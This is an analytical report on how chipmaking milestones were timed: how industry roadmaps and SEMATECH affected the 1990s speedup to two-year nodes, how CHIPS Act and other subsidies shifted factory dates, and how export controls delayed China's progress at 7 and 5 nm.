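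But knowing about a limit doesn't tell experts when it will matter. In 2001, their forecast for when optical lithography would fail was more than three nodes too early. Experts can also overlook limits. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, cites a 2004 quantum computing roadmap that forecast machines with 50 quantum bits by 2012, and attributes this optimism to relying on solutions that nobody had yet developed or tested.

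Extrapolation cannot date a milestone that has no numerical history. Before EUV lithography entered production, there were no past EUV production dates to extend, so there is no statistical forecast to compare with the experts' nine-year error.

Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion and extrapolation side by side. One way is to extrapolate a range of dates from the trend, then ask experts which obstacles lie within it. In 2012, extrapolation gave a range of roughly 2016 to 2024 for the exaflop machine. DARPA's panel had already shown that power consumption would be a serious obstacle, which was a good reason to favour the years after 2020.

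## Did shared roadmaps and research consortia speed the industry up?

In the late 1990s the chip industry began introducing a new node every two years instead of every three, and it reached 130 nm two to three years earlier than it would have at the old pace. Shared roadmaps and SEMATECH, the consortium that helped write them, probably contributed. But chipmakers also had commercial reasons to hurry, and nobody has separated the effect of those from the effect of policy.

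### The plan to reach 120 nm by 2000

The federal MicroTech 2000 plan was openly intended to bring a date forward. Nearly 100 people from chipmakers, toolmakers, universities and government considered whether US companies could make a 1-gigabit SRAM chip (the type of memory used for cache) with 120 nm features by 2000. The table compares the plan's schedule, which Spencer and Seidel reproduce, with the industry's 1992 roadmap and the dates in the 2001 edition of the ITRS.

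| Feature size | MicroTech 2000 | 1992 roadmap | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 120 nm | 2000 | 2004 | about mid-2001 |

The last date assumes the industry took half a year to get from 130 nm, the node of 2001, to 120 nm. That puts the industry about a year and a half behind the federal plan and two and a half years ahead of the roadmap that replaced it. Manufacturers' later data would put it about two and a half years behind the plan and a year and a half ahead of the roadmap. But the plan's target was only engineering samples and early production, so the industry may have been less far behind it than these figures suggest.

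The chip itself was much further off. Processor cache in 2001 had 184 million transistors per square centimetre, or about 31 million bits at six transistors per bit. At that density, a gigabit (1,074 million bits) would cover

1,074 / 31 ≈ 35 square centimetres

which is far too large for a practical chip. A dedicated memory chip can be denser than cache, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

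Nobody carried out the plan on the schedule it set. The advisory committee behind it finished its work in 1992 and asked the Semiconductor Industry Association to take over. A group working with Gordon Moore, the Intel chairman after whom Moore's law is named, updated the plan into the 1992 roadmap, which had three years between nodes. The industry's doubts about the cost were understandable, because a company that has to recover the cost of a generation in two years instead of three needs 50 percent more profit from each year of sales. Within a few years, however, the industry was moving at nearly the speed it had declined to commit to.

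### How a published date can change the outcome

A new node needs lithography machines, resists, masks, etching tools and much else, mostly from different companies. Production can start only when the last of them is ready:

start of production = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

where each t is the date on which one supplier is ready. A toolmaker that finishes a year before the others has paid for its haste and has nobody to sell to, so each supplier aims for the date on which it expects the rest to be ready. Suppose that all of them could be ready in two years at some extra cost, but all expect the others to take three. The industry then takes three years, and no supplier can change that alone. A date that everyone believes could.

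In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Flamm (2004) suggests that through the 1980s companies kept to the three-year schedule of Moore's law because they thought their competitors would, even though it may not otherwise have been the most profitable pace. In the early 1990s the US industry started to plan the schedule jointly, with toolmakers taking part directly. Of the 839 experts who worked on the 2001 ITRS, 445 came from chipmakers, 185 from equipment and materials suppliers, and most of the rest from universities and research institutes.

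The 1994 roadmap also suggested how to divide the research, according to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. Companies were to fund the next two generations themselves, everyone would share the research for the two after that, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the work on anything more distant. But the roadmaps had no budget and no plan for carrying out the research. Kyu concludes that they served as a guide for decisions and a pace-setter, and notes that few people have studied whether they affected the industry.

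Competition can also lead companies to beat the roadmap's dates. The 2001 ITRS says that companies that want to lead the industry often treat its figures as targets to reach "ahead of schedule", which quickly makes many of the figures obsolete. If every leading company aims to be a year earlier than the published date, publishing the forecast will make it a year too late. Some of the pull-ins of the 1990s may therefore be a result of the roadmap rather than a fault in it.

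Neither coordination nor a race explains the record very well. If companies had simply coordinated on the published dates, they would have kept to the roadmaps' three-year pace, but they moved faster. A race to beat the schedule explains that better. But companies can beat a date only if somebody knows how to do the work, and the same race did not produce a 10 GHz processor or bring EUV into production on time.

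Roadmap dates also moved too often to be a firm commitment. Kyu traces the forecast area of a DRAM cell in 2013 through successive editions. The 2001 edition gave 0.0041 square micrometres, the 2003 edition relaxed this to 0.0061, the 2011 edition tightened it to 0.0031, and the 2013 edition relaxed it again to 0.0047. A toolmaker planning several years ahead could hardly have relied on these figures.

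### What SEMATECH did

SEMATECH began as a response to Japan. In the late 1970s, the Japanese government and chipmakers had jointly funded research, and both countries believed it had greatly improved Japanese manufacturing. In 1987 a US defence advisory board warned that the decline of American chipmakers could threaten national security. The Defense Department then agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget, and the member companies paid the rest. Flamm counts 13 founding members, while Gargini counts 14. The founding members together accounted for at least three-quarters of US chip sales. Foreign companies could not join, and SEMATECH turned away Japan's NEC in 1988 even though NEC had a US factory.

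SEMATECH's planners originally wanted US manufacturers to be competitive by 1993, with a 350 nm process, and the consortium demonstrated tools for that process by the end of that year. But Gargini, who worked at Intel at the time, recalls that in the consortium's first years no company really wanted to share its secrets and the effort stalled. Around 1990 SEMATECH turned to helping US toolmakers. By some forecasts, these companies would be out of business by the middle of the decade, but by then they held about half of the combined US and Japanese share of the equipment market.

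This is fairly good evidence that SEMATECH helped American toolmakers, although Gargini has no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. It is weaker evidence that SEMATECH made chips arrive earlier, because American chipmakers could have used Japanese tools if the domestic suppliers had failed. Intel had been buying lithography machines from Nikon since 1983.

SEMATECH's technical planning had mixed results as well. Its early workshops recognised that chips with more than two layers of metal would need each layer flattened, so the consortium worked on polishing wafers, which became a standard step. The lithography workshop considered X-rays for 350 nm, but did not foresee that factories could reach that size with the ultraviolet light they already used. According to Spencer and Seidel, the industry did not settle on this approach until 1994.

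SEMATECH came closest to targeting a world-first date in 1992, when a new chief executive and a new long-range plan put more emphasis on shortening the time between technologies. Flamm takes this seriously as a possible cause of the two-year pace. Specific targets announced by a large group of chipmakers may have been enough, because they gave toolmakers reason to expect a faster cycle. But the industry roadmap of the same year, which SEMATECH helped to organise, still had three years between nodes, so a toolmaker reading both would have received contradictory signals.

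Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested two hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. Spending should rise if the consortium committed members to research they would otherwise have left to others, and fall if it let them share results and avoid duplication. They compared members with other US chip companies before and after SEMATECH was founded, and estimated that membership cut the members' combined research spending by about $300 million, which supports the sharing hypothesis.

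Sharing may have given the members the same research for less money. If so, the case for the subsidy is weaker, since companies that save money by cooperating have a reason to fund the cooperation themselves. The study also doesn't show whether sharing affected dates, because a company can spend less and still finish on time. The members were mostly large, established firms, so if smaller companies were increasing their research for unrelated reasons, the comparison would exaggerate the cut in members' research spending.

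### Evidence from chip prices

Economists became interested in the two-year cycle because chip prices fell unusually fast in the late 1990s. To work out how much of the fall came from technology, Flamm starts from a simple identity:

cost per component = (cost per unit of silicon area × area per chip) / components per chip

He assumes that the cost of a given area of working silicon stays constant. Each new node halves the area of a component, so cost per component also halves. Better design can reduce the area further, by a factor K. If a new node arrives every T years, the annual fall in cost is

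1 − (K/2)^(1/T)

From the history of DRAM, Flamm puts K at about 0.7.

| | New node every 3 years | New node every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Finer lines only (K = 1) | 21% a year | 29% a year |
| With design gains (K = 0.7) | 30% a year | 41% a year |

The three-year figure with design gains matches the average fall in DRAM prices of about 30 percent a year from 1974 to 1995. *Measuring Moore's Law* gives a similar long-run range for the fall in the cost of manufacturing a transistor, 20 to 30 percent a year. But DRAM prices fell by 64 percent a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1998, and Intel's processor prices fell by 62 percent a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999. A faster cycle can account for a fall of about 41 percent a year. Flamm attributes the rest to temporary causes, such as swings in demand and stronger competition.

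In *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006) tested whether the change in prices was more than noise. They searched for dates when the average rate of price decline changed, and found one in 1994 for processors and one at the end of 1995 for DRAM. Both rates changed again in late 2001, although the evidence for DRAM was weaker. They then used the financial accounts of Intel and Micron, the largest US maker of DRAM, to separate price per transistor into cost per transistor and the markup over cost.

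For DRAM, most of the faster decline in prices came from the markup, which had been rising before 1995 and then fell. Costs also contributed. Micron's cost per transistor had been falling by nearly 25 percent a year, and it fell almost twice as fast after 1995. For Intel, changes in price per transistor explained only about a quarter of the faster decline. Aizcorbe and colleagues think the remainder probably reflects improvements in processors beyond the number of transistors, though it also includes any errors in their data.

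After 2001, prices fell more slowly again, even though new nodes kept arriving at the faster pace. This is a problem for the economist Dale Jorgenson's 2001 view, which linked the steep fall in prices to the change from three-year to two-year cycles. The cycle did change, but prices cannot be used to tell when. Aizcorbe and colleagues used roadmaps, other technical indicators and interviews with industry experts, and could date the change only to between 1993 and 1998. That range runs from soon after SEMATECH adopted its new plan to after its federal funding had stopped.

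### Why companies would have hurried anyway

Intel decided to speed up before there was an industry roadmap. In Gargini's account, it had given up DRAM, was four years behind Japanese companies in technology, and chose in 1989 to introduce a new process every two years. To save a year, its factories copied each process exactly from the development group, without the usual changes to reduce cost. Intel's wafers became more expensive than anyone else's, but its processors earned enough to cover the expense.

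This decision can't explain the whole change either. Gargini adds that Intel remained behind in process technology throughout the 1990s and owed its success to launching products faster. By Kyu's dates, Intel took nearly three years to get from 350 to 250 nm, which it reached in January 1998. Only the next two steps took less than two years each.

The McKinsey Global Institute and Aizcorbe separately stressed competition between Intel and its main rival, AMD. But their argument was about prices, and competition can reduce a company's markup without bringing forward its next process. Competition in memory chips is more relevant to the node dates, because the ITRS defined them by DRAM. Most of the leading DRAM makers were Korean or Japanese and did not belong to SEMATECH in the mid-1990s. Samsung joined a rival consortium in Japan instead.

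American policy could still have influenced foreign companies indirectly, because toolmakers sell to customers in many countries and the Semiconductor Industry Association gave its roadmap away worldwide. But if foreign companies were setting the pace, a subsidy to their American competitors is unlikely to be the main cause of the speedup.

Personal computers also sold so well in the mid-1990s that a faster cycle, which had looked too expensive in 1991, could pay for itself. Better tools, some of which came from SEMATECH's work with suppliers, made the faster cycle technically possible. These causes probably strengthened each other, since high demand made each new process more profitable and competition made it riskier to wait. Even with much better data, a study would therefore struggle to separate their contributions to the two-year pace.

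### Public research decades before production

Governments may have had more influence on technologies that companies considered too far off to fund. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reported an early demonstration of the technique that became EUV lithography. US national laboratories developed it further with federal money until the mid-1990s. When that funding ended, Intel and other chipmakers agreed to pay the laboratories about $250 million to continue, and in 2001 the laboratories completed a full-scale test machine. EUV reached high-volume production 18 years later.

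The FinFET took less time. In 1997 DARPA began funding Chenming Hu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, to develop transistors smaller than 25 nm. The group demonstrated a FinFET in 1998, and Intel started selling chips with FinFETs in 2012. The 14-year gap fits Kyu's estimate that breakthroughs on the roadmap typically took 12 to 15 years to reach mass production.

It is unclear in either case how many years the public money saved. Hitachi engineers had already built a similar upright transistor in 1989, so the idea did not depend on DARPA. Chipmakers also had little reason to adopt the FinFET while ordinary transistors still worked well enough. The research may mainly have ensured that a replacement was ready when they needed one, which would have prevented a delay but not brought the date forward.

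Companies paid for much of the later work on EUV. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together promised ASML about €1.4 billion for research on EUV and 450 mm wafers. But the chipmakers took over funding the laboratories only after a decade of work had shown the method was promising. Without that early work, EUV would probably have arrived later than it did, in 2019, perhaps by several years.

### How much credit policy deserves

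If the industry would have kept at least the three-year pace without help, policy can account for at most the two to three years gained at 130 nm.

The timing of the subsidy suggests that policy accounted for only a small part of the speedup. Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in fiscal 1996, before the industry reached 250 nm, and the faster pace continued for years afterwards. Research takes time to reach factories, so some of the later gains may have come from the earlier spending, but the industry did not need a continuing subsidy to keep up the pace.

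Permission to cooperate may have mattered more than the money. A 1984 law partly exempted registered research consortia from antitrust rules, and Flamm thinks it was important in letting competitors plan a roadmap together. The roadmap cost only about $1 million a year, which was very good value if it brought even one node forward by a few months.

American policy seems to deserve credit for between zero and about one year of the gain at 130 nm. This is a judgement, since there is no second chip industry without SEMATECH to compare with. The figure would be about one year if coordination among toolmakers was a real obstacle and SEMATECH's 1992 plan helped to remove it, and zero if Intel's strategy, Asian competition and the demand for computers would have produced the same pace anyway.

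Whatever caused the gain, it didn't last. Starting from 350 nm in 1995, a steady three-year pace would have reached the 18 nm half-pitch of 2020's leading processors after

3 × ln(350/18) / ln(1/0.7) ≈ 25 years

or in 2020, exactly when the industry had it. The comparison mixes memory and processors, so it could be off by a year or two. It also doesn't mean that hurrying was pointless, because an industry that had moved more slowly in the 1990s would have met the same physical obstacles later and might have reached 18 nm well after 2020.

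## Has public money for factories brought production dates forward?

Public money has helped move advanced chipmaking to the United States, but it has probably not made any node arrive earlier worldwide. TSMC's subsidised factories in Arizona start making each node about four and a half years after its factories in Taiwan. Most subsidised factories are behind the dates their owners first announced, and customers' orders seem to have affected those dates more than grants did.

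### From award to volume production

The main American programme is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for chip factories. The Act also created a 25 percent tax credit for buildings and equipment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. The department negotiates an award with each company and pays it in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones. It signed the final contracts with TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung in November and December 2024, more than two years after the Act.

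A company also needs a site and permits before it can build. Micron announced a factory in Clay, New York, in October 2022 but didn't pour the first concrete until July 2026 (박, 2026, *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*). Much of that time went on environmental review, which a grant can't shorten. Federal funding can add another review, though Congress exempted many chip projects from this in October 2024.

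Builders then put up the shell, a large hall supplied with filtered air, power, gases and very pure water. Money helps at this stage because a company can hire more crews. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), VerWey found that American factories took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production, compared with 654 in Taiwan and 584 in Japan. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years, but many factories in VerWey's sample were smaller and simpler.

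Equipment accounts for most of the cost of an advanced factory, and a company with enough cash can order it early. But only ASML makes EUV machines, so a subsidy may just move one factory ahead of another in the queue. Installing the equipment also takes experienced technicians, and TSMC blamed a shortage of them in July 2023 when it postponed production in Arizona from 2024 to 2025.

Engineers next qualify the factory by running test wafers until the chips meet their specifications and customers approve them. At the most advanced nodes, a wafer takes roughly three months to go through more than a thousand steps. If engineers need four rounds of changes, each based on the last one's results, qualification takes about a year. More money pays for more experiments in each round, but it doesn't make the rounds much shorter. The same limit applies to improving yield, the share of chips that work,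 as production grows.

Once tools arrive at a factory, experience may do more than public money to shorten the wait for volume production. TSMC received the first tools for its first Arizona factory in December 2022 and started volume production about two years later. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) puts the arrival of tools at the second factory in the last quarter of 2026. TSMC plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, less than a year later.

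### Announced dates and current dates

The table covers the main subsidised projects at the leading edge. Dates are for volume production where the company gave that date, and otherwise for first output or the start of operations.

| Factory | Node | First date (announced in) | Date as of late 2026 | Public money | Main reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm | 2024 (2020) | started late 2024 | up to $6.6bn in grants and $5bn in loans for all three | shortage of installers, later made up |
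| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | 2026 (2022) | third quarter of 2027 | as above | postponed to 2028, then moved up as demand grew |
| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm and A16 | by end of decade (2024) | unchanged | as above | – |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2 nm, first planned as 4 nm | second half of 2024 (2021) | 2027 | up to $4.7bn | few customers until 2025 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A | 2024 (2021) | started late 2025 | up to $7.9bn across four states | process delays |
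| Intel Arizona, Fab 62 | not announced | 2024 (2021) | end of 2028 | as above | customer demand |
| Intel Ohio, first | not announced | 2025 (2022) | 2030–2031 | as above | customer demand |
| Micron Idaho, first | DRAM | 2025 (2022) | mid-2027 | up to $6.2bn with New York | slump in memory sales |
| Micron New York, first | DRAM | second half of the 2020s (2022) | 2030 | as above | environmental review |
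| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | 2027 (2022) | October 2027 to March 2028 | about ¥2.4tn in research aid, ¥250bn in equity | – |

The eight factories whose first production date specified a year have slipped by a median of about a year and a half. That figure could still grow, since only two of them have started production. TSMC's second factory, one of the six that haven't, is a year behind its original date but ahead of the date TSMC gave in 2024. In October 2026 TSMC's chairman described it as slightly ahead of plan, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

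The date for Micron's New York factory is uncertain. 박 gave 2029 for the first DRAM, but *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) reported in December that Micron expected the first wafers in 2030. In an October 2026 press release from Micron, New York's governor called the company "months ahead of schedule". That seems to refer to a later schedule, because in 2022 Micron planned to start construction in 2024. The Idaho date is from December 2025, when Micron moved first output up from the second half of 2027.

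The grants gave companies an incentive to keep to their dates, since payment depended on milestones. For Intel this incentive disappeared in August 2025, when the US government converted most of Intel's award into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The new terms dropped the project milestones and gave Intel about $5.7 billion sooner than planned.

### Grants without customers

Samsung's factory in Taylor allows a rough comparison between the effects of a grant and an order. Samsung signed its final grant award in December 2024, but it had few customers for the site and was in no hurry to equip it. In July 2025 Tesla ordered $16.5 billion worth of chips. CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) attributes the faster construction that followed to Tesla's order. By September 2026 the factory was reportedly fully booked (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Taylor fab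 reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins*).

Even with customers waiting, the start was later than expected. CNews had expected trial production by early October, but in November *Samsung Texas plant could enter trial chip production by next month* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that it might begin in December. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) described yield and stable output as the remaining challenges. Reports put Samsung's 2 nm yield at about 60 percent earlier in 2026 and about 80 percent later, which means a third more working chips from the same wafers. But a new factory still has to reproduce that yield.

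Intel's Ohio project, by contrast, is now five to six years behind its original date. Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays* explains that Intel slowed construction to match spending to customer demand. Intel gave the same reason to Vugrincic (2026), in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*. In Arizona, Intel finished the shell of Fab 62 well before it began installing production tools in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*), so a finished building is weak evidence that production is near.

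Waiting for customers can also leave a chipmaker short of capacity. James (2026) notes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. If a grant had required Intel to finish them regardless of orders, they might have been ready for the AI boom, but in 2024 they looked more likely to stand empty.

Japan has come closest to paying for a factory before the factory has customers. Rapidus, founded in 2022, had never manufactured a chip before it started a pilot line in April 2025. It receives research aid and state investment, and Japan's three largest banks plan to lend it about ¥2 trillion, with the government guaranteeing around 80 percent, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus* reports that the industry ministry wants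 to raise the state's equity from ¥250 billion to ¥650 billion.

In November 2026 Rapidus still held to its original target of starting mass production in fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). But Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) quotes an investor who says the biggest question facing the company is whose orders will fill the factory. Rapidus could start production on time and still take years to produce many chips.

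### How far behind the first factory?

If a subsidised factory starts making a node after another site has reached volume production, it could have changed only when volume production began in its own country, not when it first began anywhere.

| Subsidised factory | Node | First volume production elsewhere | Production at the site | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm, a version of 5 nm | 2020 for 5 nm, 2022 for this version | late 2024 | 4½, or 2½ to 3 |
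| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | December 2022 | third quarter of 2027 | about 4½ |
| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm | late 2025 | by end of decade | 4 to 5 at most |
| Samsung Taylor | 2 nm | 2025 | 2027 | about 2 |
| Rapidus | 2 nm | late 2025 | October 2027 to March 2028 | 2 to 2½ |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A | none | late 2025 | 0 |

Construction explains only part of TSMC's delay. Its engineers develop each process in Taiwan and usually start production near the development lines, where they can solve problems quickly. Taiwan's government also wants TSMC's foreign factories to stay at least a generation behind. Under the 2020 plan, Arizona was already due to start making 5 nm chips four years after Taiwan, so most of the delay was intended.

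Fab 52 is the only factory in the table that could have affected a world-first date, because Intel's 18A started at about the same time as TSMC's rival 2 nm process. But Intel had to get the process to work, and its federal award mainly supported factories, so more money for buildings would probably not have made 18A ready sooner. The award may still have spared Intel from choosing between building factories and funding research while it was losing money.

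Subsidies may have a larger effect on when a particular country starts making advanced chips. Rapidus would almost certainly not exist without state support. TSMC, also with public money, plans to make 3 nm chips at its second factory in Japan in 2028. Rapidus would give Japan its first chips at 3 nm or better up to about a year before that. With neither subsidy, Japan might have had no date for these nodes.

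### Europe's 20 percent target

The European Union set a target for its share of production instead of a date for a node. By 2030 it wants to make 20 percent of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by value. The EU Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, was supposed to help reach that target with at least €43 billion of public and other policy-driven investment, matched by a similar amount from companies.

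The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) concludes that the Act is very unlikely to be enough. The European Commission's own forecast from July 2024 has the EU's share of the whole chip market rising from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030. That is growth of about 2.2 percent a year, so if it continued at the same rate, the delay would be

ln(20/11.7) / ln(1.022) ≈ 25 years

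and the EU would reach 20 percent around 2055. This is a rough figure, since a few large factories could change the share quickly in either direction.

The EU would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030 because it needs to double its share of a fast-growing market. Quadrupling capacity over ten years requires growth of about 15 percent a year. From 2012 to 2022, European capacity grew by 63 percent, or 5 percent a year, but the EU's share of world production fell. The Commission directly controls only about €4.5 billion of the planned money, and most of the rest depends on member states and companies.

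The target also had a faulty starting point. The Commission took 10 percent as the EU's share in 2020, but the auditors found that this figure measured the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, wherever they made their chips. Under the target, cutting-edge chips are those below 5 nm, and in 2020 only factories in Taiwan and South Korea had reached even 5 nm. Europe was therefore starting from about zero in cutting-edge chips, and a forecast of 11.7 percent of the whole market doesn't show how close it would get to the target for them.

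Intel began Europe's first volume production with EUV at a factory in Ireland in the same month the Act took effect, but it had been building that factory since 2019. Intel also planned two advanced factories in Magdeburg, Germany, for 2027, with nearly €10 billion in state aid, but cancelled them in 2025. The auditors had warned that one cancellation could have a significant effect because so few companies account for the planned investment.

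The Council of the European Union welcomed the audit in 2025 but restated the 20 percent target. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission was legally required to evaluate the Act by September 2026.

### What would companies have done without the money?

Companies had announced four of the six American sites before Congress passed the CHIPS Act: TSMC's in Arizona, both of Intel's, and Samsung's in Taylor. Micron announced its two in the months after. But the four earlier plans already assumed public help. TSMC referred in its 2020 announcement to a commitment of support from the federal government and Arizona, and Intel warned in January 2022 that the size and pace of its Ohio project would depend heavily on federal money.

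The timing of the payments limits how much the grants could have helped TSMC's first Arizona factory. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) dates both the final award and the start of volume production to late 2024, so TSMC had built and equipped the factory before it received the grant. The expectation of a grant may have kept the project going, and the tax credit lowered its cost, but neither prevented the shortage of technicians.

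Companies' statements about what they would do without a subsidy are hard to use as evidence. TSMC has told officials in Texas that a property tax abatement would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion factory there, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. A company negotiating for a subsidy has a strong incentive to say this. Even if the claim is true, TSMC might build the same factory elsewhere at about the same time.

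Research on ordinary state and local incentives suggests that most don't change the decision. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, estimated that they tip between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them towards the place offering the money. The CHIPS Act pays a much larger share of the cost, so it probably changes more decisions. However, part of it only cancels out a disadvantage. A 2020 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group put the ten-year cost of a factory about 30 percent higher in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. A subsidy of

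1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 23 percent

of that cost would make an American factory as cheap as a Taiwanese one. Up to that point, the money affects where a company builds and gives it little reason to build sooner.

A larger subsidy could also bring forward the date when a new factory becomes profitable. Suppose a company builds as soon as expected sales are high enough to repay the cost, and sales grow by a factor g each year. If a subsidy covers a share s of the cost, the company needs correspondingly lower sales and can start earlier by

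time gained = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

With a subsidy of 35 percent and costs 30 percent higher than in Taiwan, the net cost is 1.3 × 0.65 ≈ 0.85 times the Taiwanese cost, so s = 0.15. The company gains 1.7 years if sales grow by 10 percent a year, but about seven months if they grow by 30 percent. Subsidies therefore seem to change dates least during a boom, when companies are already building as fast as they can. Both figures are overestimates, because the tax credit doesn't cover running costs and a company can't build faster than permits, tools and qualification allow. Any gain would be in the dates for volume production, since extra capacity doesn't make a new process ready earlier.

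Subsidies could still speed up progress indirectly if chipmakers learn from producing more chips. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) found that government support had been vital to the industry's growth. Their preliminary estimates suggest that learning from production brings smaller benefits than many people assume, but that much of the benefit spreads across borders. An American or Japanese subsidy may therefore partly benefit chipmakers elsewhere.

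The tax credit may have affected the start of construction more directly. As Congress wrote it in 2022, it covers only factories whose construction begins by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona phase on 4 December 2026, and Samsung planned to start a second factory in Taylor before the end of the year. Demand was also unusually strong, so the deadline may have made little difference. Breaking ground early also doesn't guarantee early production, as Fab 62 shows.

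### Security of supply as the purpose

Supporters of these programmes can reply that the main aim was to protect the supply of chips, not to speed up production. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a blockade or war could cut them off. A factory in Arizona would then be valuable even if it made chips that Taiwan had been making for four years. *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (tradingcenter.it, 2026) reports that Apple expected to get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026 and that AMD had already shipped millions of server processors made there.

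This is a good answer to the complaint that subsidies haven't brought new nodes forward, but a weaker defence of late factories, because a plant provides no protection until it is running. Intel's delay in Ohio means the United States will wait at least five years longer than planned for that capacity. AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. As long as TSMC does most of this packaging in Taiwan, AI processors made in Arizona will still depend on Taiwan.

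For Europe, security of supply is an argument against the 20 percent target. Carmakers suffered badly in the shortage that followed the pandemic, but the auditors point out that cutting-edge chips were not the main problem. European companies mostly needed chips at 65 to 90 nm, and more than 30 percent of the EU's imports of such mainstream chips came from China. Factories for these older nodes would do more than cutting-edge ones to prevent another such shortage, though they would add nothing to Europe's share of chips below 5 nm.

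## How far have export controls delayed chipmaking in China?

Export controls have probably delayed 5 nm-class production in China by between one and four and a half years. They had no visible effect on when China reached 14 nm and at most a small effect on when it reached 7 nm. They may have slowed China's progress in ordinary DRAM but given the country a reason to start making high-bandwidth memory sooner.

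### Which tools China cannot buy

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government blocked the sale at the last minute in 2019 under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That left Chinese factories with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, including the 193 nm immersion machines that chipmakers elsewhere used before EUV.

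The United States also restricts sales to particular companies through its Entity List, which requires their suppliers to apply for a licence. It added Huawei to the list in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the flash memory maker YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

In October 2022 Washington extended the controls from named companies to types of factory. The rules restrict the supply of American tools and staff to any Chinese factory that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits in 2023, and the Dutch limits covered the best immersion machines. In December 2024 Washington restricted more tools, along with high-bandwidth memory. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*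 (2026) reports that most of these controls were still in force in September 2026.

Chinese companies bought heavily before and between these rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. One estimate puts their stock of DUV machines at 340 or more, whereas in late 2023 they had fewer than half as many.

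The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion machines to all of China and end tool servicing at five Chinese companies. In December, Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. The production dates below therefore come from factories that lacked EUV but could still buy many other foreign tools and have them repaired.

### SMIC's 14, 7 and 5 nm dates

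SMIC says little about its most advanced processes, so the best evidence comes from teardowns, in which analysts buy a product, cut open the chip and measure it under an electron microscope. A teardown shows that SMIC could make the chip by a certain date, but not how many it made or how many it threw away.

A phone that sells in the millions is better evidence of volume production. The table assumes SMIC began volume production of its 7 nm-class chips half a year before the phones went on sale, as TSMC did. N+1, N+2 and N+3 are SMIC's names for successive versions of its 7 nm process.

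| Process | First identified chip | SMIC volume production | TSMC volume production | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | Kirin 710A phone processor, 2020 | late 2019 | mid-2015 (16 nm) | about 4½ |
| 7 nm (N+1, N+2) | bitcoin-mining chip, 2022 | about early 2023 | April 2018 | almost 5 |
| Improved 7 nm (N+3) | Kirin 9030 phone processor, late 2025 | about mid-2025 | 2020 (6 nm) | about 5 |
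| 5 nm | none | not reached | second quarter of 2020 | more than 6½ |

China's first 7 nm chip was a bitcoin-mining chip, which is small and consists of many copies of one simple circuit, so a factory with poor yields can still make some to sell. It may have been shipping since 2021, which would put China's first sample a little over three years behind TSMC's volume production. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* counts from the Kirin 9000S, a 2023 phone processor that SMIC made on its N+2 process, which gives a lag of almost five years. The 2023 date is closer to the ITRS definition of production.

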